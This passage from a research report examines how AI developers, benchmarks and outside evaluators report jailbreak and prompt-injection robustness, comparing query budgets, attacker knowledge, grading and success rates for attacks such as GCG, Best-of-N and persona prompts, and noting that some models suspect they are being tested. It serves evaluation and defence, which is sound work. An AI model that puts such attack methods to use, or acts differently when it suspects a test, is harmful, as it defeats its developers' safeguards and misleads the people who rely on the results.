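Nguyen and colleagues list the records that would allow more corrections. Testers should keep every prompt and response in order, note which search each belongs to, and save the scores and decisions that made the attack stop or select an answer. They should also log failed calls and retries, and the grader's version, instructions, threshold and original component scores. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim to have all of these records for their own experiments.

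## What AI developers disclose

The company that ran a test normally keeps such detailed records private. The public gets a system card or safety report, a launch post and news coverage. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 is 212 pages long, according to VentureBeat, so most people read robustness claims in summaries that leave out most of the five conditions.

### The main claims of five developers

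Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 in September and announced two newer models in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI gave its main jailbreak figure for GPT-6 Astra in the post *Path to Astra*. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index page lists an October card for Gemini 4 Argon. Meta (2026) reported on Muse Spark 1.1 in July, and Axios covered a newer version in September in *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). The latest xAI card found for this report is the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, although FAR.AI has since tested Grok 4.5.

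| Model | Document | Main jailbreak claim | Main prompt-injection claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | System card, 22 September 2026 | No evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak | Similar to or better than Claude Opus 5 on every test reported |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Launch post, 9 November 2026 | Safeguards as robust as Fable 5.1's | Not found |
| GPT-6 Astra | *Path to Astra*, September 2026 | Refuses 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests | Not found |
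| Gemini 4 Argon | Model card, updated 13 October 2026 | Not found | Not found |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Evaluation report, 9 July 2026 | Mitigations reduce the remaining risk to "moderate or lower" | Not found |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Safety report not found; released 2 September 2026 | Not found | Not found |
| Grok 4.20 | System card, 7 April 2026 | Not found | Not found |

"Not found" means only that no such claim turned up, and doesn't imply that the developer decided not to disclose one. The Gemini 4 Argon card may well contain both figures.

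The next table shows how many of the five conditions each claim states. The coding was done for this report, and no developer has checked it. It covers only the wording of each claim, so a condition marked "absent" may appear elsewhere in the same document.

| Claim | Attacker's knowledge | Query budget | Turns | Human or automated | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5: no critical-severity jailbreak | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly stated (a severity level) |
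| Fable 5.2: as robust as Fable 5.1 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Astra: refuses 91.5% | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly stated (refusals) |
| Muse Spark 1.1: mitigations reduce risk | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Claude Opus 5: 2.0% prompt-injection success within 15 attempts | Absent | Stated | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The last row is included for contrast. Its claim, from a July card, is the only one in the table that fully states any condition.

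### From universal to critical

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it claimed that thousands of hours of red-teaming had produced no universal jailbreak. In September, it instead wrote in both its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and the card for Opus 5.5 that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

"Critical" is presumably the top level of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that Anthropic drafted over the summer. In that case, the claim would still be true if testers had found a universal jailbreak that rated only "high". The claim gives readers more information about harm than the June claim did, but less about breadth, and it no longer includes how long anyone searched.

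Anthropic's other robustness claims are mostly comparisons. It calls the cyber safeguards on Opus 5.5 comparably robust to those on Fable 5.1. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), it also says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. Anyone who wants to know how hard Fable 5.2 is to jailbreak has to look up Fable 5.1 and trust that both tests used the same attackers, budget and grader. A better attack could also make both models easier to break without making the comparison false.

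The claim about Fable 5.2 needs good evidence because Anthropic has also made the model less restrictive. In early testing across its products, the company recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests than with Fable 5.1. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. The new classifiers may be better at leaving harmless requests alone, or they may be letting more harmful ones through. The number of blocks doesn't show which is true, but testing both versions with the same attacks would.

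Fable's design also complicates grading. When its classifiers block a request, another model answers instead (Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Claude Opus 5 for biology). A grader that looks for stock refusal phrases might count a harmless answer from the substitute as a successful attack. If testers ignore the substitute's answer, they will miss any harmful help it gives. Testers should therefore report which model's replies were graded.

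### Success rates at several attempt counts

Prompt injection is where Anthropic discloses most, and its card for Opus 4.6 is the fullest example here. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card breaks down attack success rates by the setting in which the model works, the number of attempts and whether extra safeguards were on:

| Setting | 1 attempt | By the 200th attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no extra safeguards | 0% | 0% |
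| Graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Graphical interface, with safeguards | – | 57.1% |

The coding result would badly mislead a company that planned to let the model operate a desktop. In desktop use, the safeguards prevented a little over a quarter of the successes that attackers would otherwise have had by the 200th attempt. Readers can calculate this only because Anthropic published attackers' success rates with and without the safeguards.

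Anthropic doesn't always report results both with and without safeguards. It tested Opus 5.5 as an agent in coding and computer use without the additional safeguards it applies in production. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes adaptive prompt-injection tests of Claude Haiku 5.5, most of them also without production safeguards. Testing without safeguards is useful for studying the model, but it will usually make the product look worse than it is. Customers, who buy the product with the safeguards on, still don't know how much the safeguards help.

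Anthropic reported that no attacks succeeded against its Opus 5 browser agent in 129 scenarios. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the agent was using a feature called Auto Mode, and the attack success rate without it was 3.7%. The true rate with Auto Mode could still be above zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers might try, a true rate of about 2% would produce no successes in 129 scenarios roughly 7% of the time.

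Anthropic's Opus 5 card also contains prompt-injection figures for its competitors' models. Schneier on Security quotes these success rates within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark:

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
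| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

This comparison is better than most because it uses the same benchmark and attempt limit for every model. It would still favour Claude if the attackers had developed their attacks against other companies' models, and Anthropic had an interest in publishing a chart in which Claude does best. Readers could judge the comparison better if OpenAI and Meta published results from the same test.

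The limit of 15 attempts is also much lower than the 100 in the 2025 comparison for Opus 4.5, in which attacks on rival models succeeded up to 92% of the time, according to The Decoder. The success rate on Opus 4.5 was still rising steeply after ten attempts, so the 2.0% for Opus 5 is weak evidence of how often an attacker would succeed with many more attempts.

### OpenAI's 91.5%

OpenAI's main jailbreak figure for Astra is less informative. On the company's own cyber jailbreak evaluations, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement if the test is fair.

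The figure doesn't show whether the remaining 8.5% comes from a few jailbreaks that always work or from many that work occasionally. Attackers would gain more from a few reliable jailbreaks, which they could share.

The source of the jailbreaks also matters, and OpenAI's sentence does not specify it. If OpenAI collected them from attacks that had worked on GPT-5.6 Sol or earlier models, the test would be static. The old model would do badly almost by definition, and part of Astra's improvement would come from facing attacks that nobody had designed for it. If red-teamers instead developed new attacks against Astra, 91.5% would be much more impressive.

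The 91.5% figure probably covers the model's own refusals rather than the full product, since OpenAI presents it as a result of work on the model itself. OpenAI describes three layers of protection: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that screen requests and replies, and later detection of misuse. The classifiers may catch many of the requests that Astra doesn't refuse. OpenAI also applies more conservative settings to accounts it considers higher risk, so the same jailbreak could produce different results on an ordinary account and a flagged one.

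OpenAI writes in its safety overview for Astra that the model is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer interactions. It cites offline tests and a programme of internal and external jailbreak testing, and repeats the passage in the model's system card. Readers learn that some tests went beyond single messages and that some testers came from outside the company, but not how long the interactions were or who those testers were.

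OpenAI has been more precise in the past. On its evaluations hub, it describes a measure called goodness@0.1, which it used with the StrongREJECT benchmark. For each harmful request, testers try many published jailbreak techniques and score the model's safety only against the 10% that work best. If a model withstands 36 of 40 techniques on a request, its average safety is 90%, but its goodness@0.1 is zero because the four most effective techniques all succeeded. Goodness@0.1 is closer than the average to what a competent attacker could achieve, and it can be defined in one sentence.

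The hub also lists "human-sourced" jailbreaks, which are prompts OpenAI collected from human red-teamers. Replaying them is still a static test, so a good result isn't evidence of robustness against human attackers.

### The thinnest statements

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card, from August 2026, has the least informative statement about jailbreaks of any of these documents. Under known limitations, the company says that it is "continually working to improve jailbreak resistance" and has recently strengthened its mitigations. This describes an aim rather than a result, and it would be true however easily the model could be jailbroken. Readers have to consult the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more about limitations.

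Google also divides its safety information between types of document. Besides the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, it published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers severe risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A research paper, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), describes how the company tests Gemini against attackers who hide instructions in untrusted data. The Gemini 3.7 Flash card doesn't report results for such attacks, and the paper can't provide them because it was published in May 2025 and the model was released in August 2026.

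Meta found that Muse Spark 1.1 reached its "high risk" threshold before mitigations, and released the model on the grounds that several layers of mitigations had reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". Meta says that it validated these mitigations. Because the release decision depended on them working, the attacks used in the validation are among the most useful details Meta could disclose.

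In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi proposes a test for safety disclosures: an outside reader should be able to follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, the mitigations and the remaining risk. If a step is missing, the public gets only a summary of the company's judgement. A statement saying only that Meta validated its mitigations is such a summary, even if the full report contains more detail.

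Meta set itself a demanding standard when it introduced its safety reports, promising to share how it tested its models and "where our evaluations fell short". The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* did this for the original model, and the report on Muse Spark 1.1 followed in July. Version 1.3 came out less than two months later, and a search turned up no separate safety report for it. Meta may consider the July report sufficient. If so, it would help to add a sentence saying that and explaining why the safeguards still work as well.

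For Grok 4.20, xAI assesses malicious use, loss of control and a set of dangerous capabilities. The company offers the model in single-agent and multi-agent modes. Robustness results from one mode might not apply to the other, because planted instructions have more places to enter when agents pass text to each other. xAI should therefore state the mode as well as the query budget with any robustness figure it publishes for this model.

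### Multi-turn tests and graders

In the summary of the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic writes that the model's single-turn harmless rate was slightly lower than Opus 5's, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting these regressions, which a single average would have hidden.

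The multi-turn result for Opus 5 on suicide and self-harm had a margin of error of plus or minus 9 percentage points. If two models each have a margin like that, a difference of less than about 13 points between them could easily be due to chance. Readers can't tell from the words "improved" and "regressed" whether a change was larger than this.

Grading errors are a bigger problem for the single-turn figures because those figures are so close to 100%. Pogorelec reports a harmless response rate of 99.71% for Haiku 5.5 with a system prompt. A model that never gave a harmful answer would get roughly that score if the grader wrongly flagged three in a thousand of its answers. None of the claims coded above includes an error rate for its grader. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noticed somewhat worse harmlessness results for Anthropic's November models, but suspects that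 in many cases Fable 5.2 was right and the grading rubric wrong. He may be right, and Anthropic could settle the question by having people check a sample of the supposed failures and publishing how often they agreed with the grader.

The mention of a system prompt with the Haiku figure is helpful because a model's safety can depend on that prompt. Anthropic wrote in its card for Fable 5 that updates to the system prompt of its own chat product had largely dealt with some weaknesses in child safety. A product built on the same model with a different system prompt might still have those weaknesses.

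None of the five conditions covers models that suspect they are being tested. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that recognises a jailbreak test might refuse more often than it would with a real attacker. Anyone testing such a model's safeguards should report how often it expressed suspicion, and ideally the jailbreak success rate with and without those cases.

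### Who the outside testers were

Developers increasingly name the organisations that tested a model before release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR, and Help Net Security also lists the UK AI Security Institute for the November models. But Mowshowitz complained that Google did not identify the external testers of Gemini 3, so nobody could ask them to confirm even the basic facts.

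Naming a tester is much less useful if the developer doesn't say what the tester did. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic cites METR's work to support its assessment of how far the model can automate AI research, which has little to do with whether someone can jailbreak it. A reader who sees METR's name in a launch post and assumes that METR attacked the safeguards may be wrong.

The tested version of a model can also differ from the released one. By Mowshowitz's account of the card, METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the model Anthropic eventually released. Testing a stronger model errs on the side of caution when the test is for dangerous capabilities. But a difference between versions could make a test of safeguards misleading, because the outside testers would not have tested any filter that Anthropic added or loosened after they finished.

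Outsiders who find jailbreaks through a bug bounty can't fill gaps in a developer's disclosures if the bounty's terms forbid them to discuss their findings. For most models, the public therefore depends on what the developer chooses to say about its own tests and everyone else's.

### Compared with the cards of 2025

AI developers publish more about their models than they did in early 2025. In April 2025, Fortune reported on a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which one AI governance expert called meagre. Google said it would publish a fuller report once per model family. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short and drew similar criticism. OpenAI released no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

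All three companies now publish more than they used to. Google DeepMind's index lists 16 Gemini cards dated 2026, and the one for Gemini 3.8 Flash is dated the day the model launched. Meta used to publish a short card and now publishes separate safety reports. OpenAI published a system card for Astra, along with a safety overview and a long post about the model's safeguards.

Anthropic disclosed more to begin with. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, counted 122 pages in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. About ten covered safety evaluations, 36 covered the most severe risks and two covered external evaluations. A separate report on the safeguards for Opus 4 added 25 pages. Less than a year later, the Opus 4.6 card was 90 pages longer than the Claude 4 card, though it covered only one model.

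Longer documents don't necessarily disclose more test conditions, and some of the older ones were quite specific. Anthropic explained in the Claude 4 card that it had generated jailbreaks with a version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 that had no safety training, as *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read* describes. Readers can therefore tell that the attacker was automated and wouldn't refuse to help. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports results on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, both with and without jailbreaks, and an attack success rate on the AgentDojo prompt-injection benchmark. Testing the same tasks with and without an attack is a simple way to separate ordinary refusals from robustness, and more developers should do it.

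Anthropic's cards provide the best evidence of improvement. In August 2025, the harmlessness figure for Opus 4.1 came from one response to each query, in English. By July 2026, the Opus 5 card included results for multi-turn conversations with margins of error, results with and without a system prompt, and prompt-injection rates for more than one number of attempts. The change at the other companies is harder to judge. OpenAI went from a carefully defined measure on its evaluations hub to "our set of cyber jailbreak evaluations", which is less precise, although its newer documents cover far more topics.

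Developers also differ in how they record changes to a card after release. In the card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic lists its later edits, even a corrected caption. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) states that the company may update a card, for instance with new evaluations, but the index shows only the date of publication or latest update. If a jailbreak figure changes between two versions, a list of edits lets readers find out whether the safeguards or the test improved.

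### What the law requires

The main laws on frontier AI require developers to manage severe risks and describe how they do it. None of the laws discussed here explicitly requires companies to publish the five conditions.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it assesses catastrophic risks and how it uses third parties to check whether its mitigations work. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how much third-party evaluators were involved.

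Such a summary could plausibly include the claim "No universal jailbreak was found in N hours." The law does not require the company to disclose what the attackers knew or how many queries they had. It also concerns catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A prompt injection that leaks one customer's emails is far below that level, so the best-documented figures in Anthropic's cards are largely voluntary.

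Two other provisions of SB 53 may matter more for robustness claims than the reporting duty. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Reporting a high refusal rate from a test that the developer knew to be weak might come close to breaking this rule, though a court would have to decide. The law also lets companies redact their documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those same concerns permit. A company that withheld its query budget on public-safety grounds would at least have to give that reason.

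New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to keep, but not publish, records of specific tests and results in enough detail for a third party to replicate the testing. Governor Kathy Hochul later negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law.

The European Union separates private from public disclosure most clearly. The safety and security chapter of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but providers of the most capable models can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking. They must test how well their safeguards work and whether people can get around them. They then send the EU's AI Office a report describing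 the evaluations and mitigations.

The public is entitled to much less than the regulator. Signatories must publish a summary of the report only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. The regulator could therefore know how many attempts a jailbreak figure is based on when customers do not. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

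A law requiring companies to state the query budget and type of grader they used would stay useful much longer than a law that set either one, which would soon be out of date.

### STREAM, a template that readers can check

STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published in August 2025, shows what such a requirement might look like. It covers tests of whether a model has dangerous chemical or biological capabilities. The researchers consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies, and included a three-page template for developers to fill in.

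Developers can use the standard when writing a model report, and outsiders can use it to check what a finished report is missing. Its items cover how the test relates to a real threat, how many questions it contains and how the developer scored the answers. If a model graded the answers, the report should explain how the developer compared its grades with human grades. Other items cover the model version, the safeguards active during testing, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the result.

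A reader can check most of these items without agreeing with the developer about whether the model is safe. For example, a reader can check whether the report states how many times the testers ran each question. If the standard is instead that safeguards be "rigorously tested", a company can always claim to have met it, because people can disagree about what counts as rigorous.

STREAM does not grade claims that safeguards resist attack, because a capability test normally has no attacker trying to get past a defence. Its items on grading, safeguards and repeated runs would apply to jailbreak tests with few changes. An adapted version would also need items on the attacker's knowledge, the number of turns and whether the attackers were people or programs. AISI's template for safeguard evaluations already covers developers' requirements and evidence, so the template could complement STREAM.

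For the Astra figure, stating the five conditions might take five short lines, and OpenAI must already know most of what they would contain.

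## What academic venues, benchmarks and third-party evaluators disclose

Academic researchers have fewer trade secrets than companies, and reviewers can send back a paper that doesn't explain how its authors attacked the model. Conferences already make authors answer questions about their experiments, but mostly about computing and statistics rather than the attacker.

### What conferences ask authors

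NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist and rejects papers submitted without one. The 2025 version covers limitations, experimental settings, statistical uncertainty and the computing resources needed to repeat the work. It also covers any important or unusual use of language models in the core method, which might include using a model to grade responses. It has no questions about the threat model or whether anyone adapted the attack to the defence.

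Authors may answer "no" to a question if they explain why, so the checklist reveals omissions more than it prevents them. A paper could answer every question properly and still test its defence only with old, fixed prompts. The 2019 checklist for image defences covers much of what this one lacks, but it was only advice to authors and reviewers, and papers did not have to follow it to be accepted.

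Other conferences put more weight on reproducibility. ICLR encourages but does not require a reproducibility statement. Since 2025, USENIX Security, a leading security conference, has expected authors to share their code and data or justify not doing so. A reader may find the query limit and the grader's instructions in the shared code, but most readers won't open it.

It is harder to establish how many papers disclose each condition. Tramèr and colleagues could estimate the share of image-defence papers that reported adaptive attacks in a given year, but for language models the evidence is mostly general judgements like the one by Nasr and colleagues. A count for each of the five conditions would be much more useful.

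*SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gathers 272 studies and labels them by how the attack or defence works, which weakness it exploits and what access the attacker needs. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey that security researchers write.) The collection could be used to count how many studies state their query budget or how well their grader performs, but someone would have to reread the studies because the labels don't cover either.

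### What the benchmarks fix

Unlike a checklist, a benchmark sets some conditions itself, and these apply to every submission. Three jailbreak benchmarks show how much a benchmark can standardize. HarmBench and JailbreakBench both date from 2024, and researchers still use them widely. MLCommons, an industry consortium, released version 0.7 of its jailbreak benchmark in February 2026, with a method but no results.

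| Condition | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | MLCommons 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Access to the model varies by attack | Access varies, and the submission states it | No access to weights, filters or system prompt |
| Query budget | Not tracked | Recorded, but with no common limit | Prompts prepared in advance |
| Turns | One | One | One |
| Human or automated attackers | Mostly automated, with some human-written jailbreaks | Mostly automated, with a human-written template | Both human edits and automated methods |
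| Grading | One trained classifier | One fixed language model | Shared graders, to be checked separately for each type of attack |

All three benchmarks fix the grader and the number of turns, which are the easiest conditions to standardise. None sets a common limit on queries, so two HarmBench results can use the same requests and classifier but involve very different amounts of attack effort. The benchmarks also don't require the attacker to know the defence.

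Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, explain why MLCommons published no scores with version 0.7. Its graders might be accurate on average but fail badly on one kind of attack, so an apparent weakness in a model could be a grading error. The paper says comparative results might mislead readers until someone had measured the graders' reliability for each family of attacks. Few benchmark creators withhold their own leaderboard for this reason, and it was probably the right decision. MLCommons has since published figures in version 1.0, which readers can check against the earlier paper's criteria.

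Most of the paper is about how to choose attacks. If a benchmark's creators pick whichever jailbreaks are popular, a new release of the benchmark may contain a different mix from the last. Suppose a model fails on 30% of one type of attack and 5% of another. With equal numbers of each, its attack success rate (ASR) is 17.5%. If the next release has one attack of the first type for every four of the second, the ASR falls to 10%, even though the model is the same.

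Maple and colleagues sort attacks by how they manipulate the prompt and want results reported for each group. Every prompt belongs to exactly one group, and future releases may add groups but not move old prompts between them. A developer could then see which kind of attack succeeded and whether that had changed since the last release.

Under this rule, the benchmark for now leaves out prompts that mix several techniques with none clearly dominant, because they don't fit into one group. Such mixtures matter in practice. FAR.AI, for example, built the attacks for its leaderboard by combining techniques. Version 0.7 also excludes multi-turn attacks, attacks in several languages and prompt injection through documents or tools, so a model could score well on the benchmark and still do badly on most of what it leaves out. The paper lists these exclusions as limits on what the results mean.

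MLCommons also discloses what it withholds and why. The paper describes attacks in general terms but omits exact templates and settings that would make attacks more effective. Maple and colleagues recommend giving qualified auditors and benchmark participants controlled access to the withheld details.

### When two results are comparable

Hong and colleagues describe every test as a combination of five components:

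⟨M, A, D, S, J⟩

M is the target model, A the attack, D the defence, S the sample of harmful requests and J the grader, called a "judger" in the paper. Each component includes its settings: the attack's budget and any language model that helps to write it, the defence's thresholds, and the grader's instructions and the rule for reading its answer. According to the paper, two results are directly comparable only when all the components and relevant settings match.

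In practice, researchers can apply this rule by changing one component and holding the other four fixed. Testers comparing two filters can then attribute the difference to D. Taken literally, the rule would allow researchers to compare a test only with a repeat of itself.

This rule is stricter than what Chouldechova and colleagues ask for. They would accept a comparison between tests with different settings if both estimate comparable quantities that bear on the claim. The stricter rule is easier to check, since a reader can go through the settings one by one without working out what each figure was meant to estimate. But it doesn't ensure that the shared settings were any good, because two defences tested with the same weak attack would satisfy it.

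Matching everything also takes a great deal of work. Hong and colleagues used 100 harmful requests, six models that they could reach only through an interface and five open-weight models that they ran themselves. Including the runs with no attack or no defence, the first group allowed 17 attack settings and 6 defence settings, and the second allowed 21 and 10. That makes

6 × 17 × 6 + 5 × 21 × 10 = 1,662 combinations

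or 166,200 responses, and three graders scored them all.

The results include a good argument against reading an ASR alone. Models often answered half of the 100 requests without any attack, so an attack could change the outcome in either direction. It could make the model answer a request it had refused, or it could garble a request that the model would otherwise have answered. On matched requests, the net effect is

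change in ASR = share that became harmful − share that became harmless

With the same attacks, the share that became harmful was nearly identical in the two groups of models, at 20.4% for the first and 21.2% for the open-weight models. The share that became harmless was 4.2% in the first group and 20.3% in the second. Attacks therefore raised the ASR by about 16 points in the first group and about one point in the second. The attacks got past the open-weight models' safeguards just as often, but those models also failed to follow many of the rewritten requests, so the net change alone makes them look almost unaffected by attacks.

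Three of the larger models tested in version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without one, perhaps partly because the attacks confused them. If testers published results for each request, before and after the attack, readers could distinguish refusals from confused responses.

Results also depend on the grader. The HarmBench classifier takes a description of the harmful behaviour along with the response, and changing the description can change its verdict on the same response. A report that names the grader but not its input therefore omits a setting that affects the result. The measured benefit of RPO, the optimised prompt that Nasr and colleagues later defeated 98% of the time, was positive with some graders and negative with others.

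Comparisons between categories of attack were also fragile. On the open-weight models, attacks that use a language model to search for jailbreaks appeared to do better as a group, but they did worse when Hong and colleagues left out one method, GPTFuzzer. They recommend publishing results for configurations rather than ranking methods in general, which seems sensible given this result.

Their own platform handles only single-turn conversations. It favours attacks that work on many models and excludes ones designed for a particular model, so a defence that does well hasn't been tested against the determined, tailored attack that Nasr and colleagues demand. The number of queries it logs may also include calls to the attacker's own model or to the grader, so two attacks with the same logged total may have sent very different numbers of requests to the target.

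Because providers can change commercial models at any time, Hong and colleagues record the model's name and the time of each test, and treat the result as a measurement on that date.

### Logging the attacker's effort

If benchmarks don't set a common budget, they can at least record what each attack used. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox from the Technical University of Munich, logs three measures for each attack:

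- **queries**, which it counts as forward passes, the times the model processes an input;
- **time**, measured by the clock;
- **FLOPs**, the number of arithmetic operations, which doesn't depend on how fast the hardware is.

The toolbox records the resources an attacker uses to find a prompt separately from those used to get harmful answers with it. GCG, which searches for a string of text, uses nearly all its resources on the search. Best-of-N does little searching but needs many responses. Suppose one attack takes 10,000 queries to find a prompt that then works on every request at the first try, and another needs no search but takes 100 queries per request. The first takes fewer queries overall only if the attacker has more than about 100 requests, which a single total would not show.

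The unit in a query count also needs a definition. A model that writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time makes a forward pass for each token, so a count of forward passes can be far larger than a count of requests. *Fair ASR* counts responses from the target. Both measures are reasonable, but two papers may use the word "queries" for different things.

*AdversariaLLM* also shows that small software errors can matter as much as the conditions in a threat model. Some attacks find sequences of tokens that no user could produce by typing text. Existing filters remove most of these sequences, but they missed some in 94% of 3,000 GCG runs, and up to 15% of the candidates that passed them were impossible to type. Fixing this and related errors raised the attack success rate by up to 28% for some models, with the attack, model and requests unchanged.

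Removing impossible prompts makes an attack stronger because more of its effort goes to prompts that can work, and the fixes also included other corrections to how the software formatted prompts. A developer who tested a defence with the faulty version would have reported a lower ASR and had no reason to suspect the tool. Reports should therefore give the version of the attack software as well as the attack's name.

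Running several requests together can also change the answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, answers produced this way with the usual software matched those from running requests one at a time in only 19% of cases, compared with 71% for the toolbox's method. Some chat formats insert today's date, so a test can change from one day to the next without anyone editing it. The toolbox stores the complete input at every step so that other researchers can find such differences.

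It also includes 13 graders from earlier work and warns users when their settings differ from the published version. The warning is an easy way to catch graders that have the same name but different thresholds.

The toolbox works mainly with open-weight models, where the tester controls everything. It doesn't directly support defences added around a model, such as SmoothLLM, which alters the prompt before it reaches the model. Its careful records are therefore least available for layered commercial systems, which are the subject of most robustness claims, though providers could keep similar logs themselves.

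### Equal budgets in CASCADE

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, set the query budgets themselves. They tested 19 attacks and 15 defences in single-turn conversations, with no access to the model's internals. They sorted the attacks into five groups and gave every attack in a group the same number of queries per goal, from 5 for simple templates to 80 for attacks that use a language model. An attack with many variants got fewer tries with each. A goal counted as achieved if any try succeeded.

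They also gave each group's budget to a baseline that repeated the unmodified request. This is what Nguyen and colleagues recommend, and it gives a useful set of figures. The table shows the share of goals, in percent, on which at least one plain request succeeded:

| Queries per goal | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58 | 4 | 16 | 46 | 7 | 5 |
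| 15 | 83 | 7 | 22 | 56 | 7 | 5 |
| 36 | 94 | 9 | 26 | 63 | 8 | 6 |
| 80 | 98 | 9 | 27 | 67 | 11 | 9 |

Five plain requests succeeded on 58% of the goals on Vicuna, but repetition gained little on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. On those two models, attacks that give the model a fictional persona did worse as a group than the plain request. An attack success rate of 99% for one of these attacks on Vicuna would look less impressive beside the 58% baseline than in a paper that reported no baseline.

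Some of the baseline successes may be grading errors. If a grader wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless responses, and its errors were independent, it would mark nearly 8% of goals as achieved after grading 80 harmless responses per goal. The measured rate on GPT-4o was 11%. Luo and Han used the HarmBench classifier, and its error rate on these responses would show how much of the 11% could be grading error.

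The query budgets are equal only within each group. One template attack had an average ASR of 49.5% with 5 queries per goal. PAP, which uses a language model, had a similar ASR of 51.5%, but with 80 queries, 16 times as many. SeqBreak, another template attack, achieved 92.5% with 36 queries, compared with 76.2% for ReNeLLM with 80. This result is easier to interpret because a larger budget could only have helped SeqBreak. The paper prints each budget beside its results, so readers can take these differences into account.

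Luo and Han conclude that no defence is best everywhere, but that well-chosen combinations greatly improve safety without making the model much less useful. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on budgets. They compared defences on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 using five representative attacks with the same budgets, and chose those attacks for their success against undefended models. An attacker who knew which filters were in place would probably have chosen or designed different attacks. They also chose Vicuna and GPT-3.5 partly because attacks on them often succeed, which makes differences between defences easier to see but tells us less about stronger models. They also checked the defences on newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini.

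One paper with equal budgets shows that a small team can set budgets, define the attack success rate (ASR) with a formula and run a fair baseline, so limited resources aren't a good excuse for leaving these out. A single paper isn't enough to show that the field is changing.

### What outside evaluators publish

Government institutes and specialist firms often have better access and more experience than academics, but the public tends to learn of their results second-hand. The next table codes five results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), FAR.AI and the security firm Gray Swan, using only the short public accounts of each. A condition coded "absent" is missing from those accounts but may be stated in a fuller document.

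| Result | Attacker's knowledge | Query budget | Turns | Human or automated | Grading | Where the account comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 within six hours | Absent | Partly stated (hours) | Absent | Absent | Absent | CNAS |
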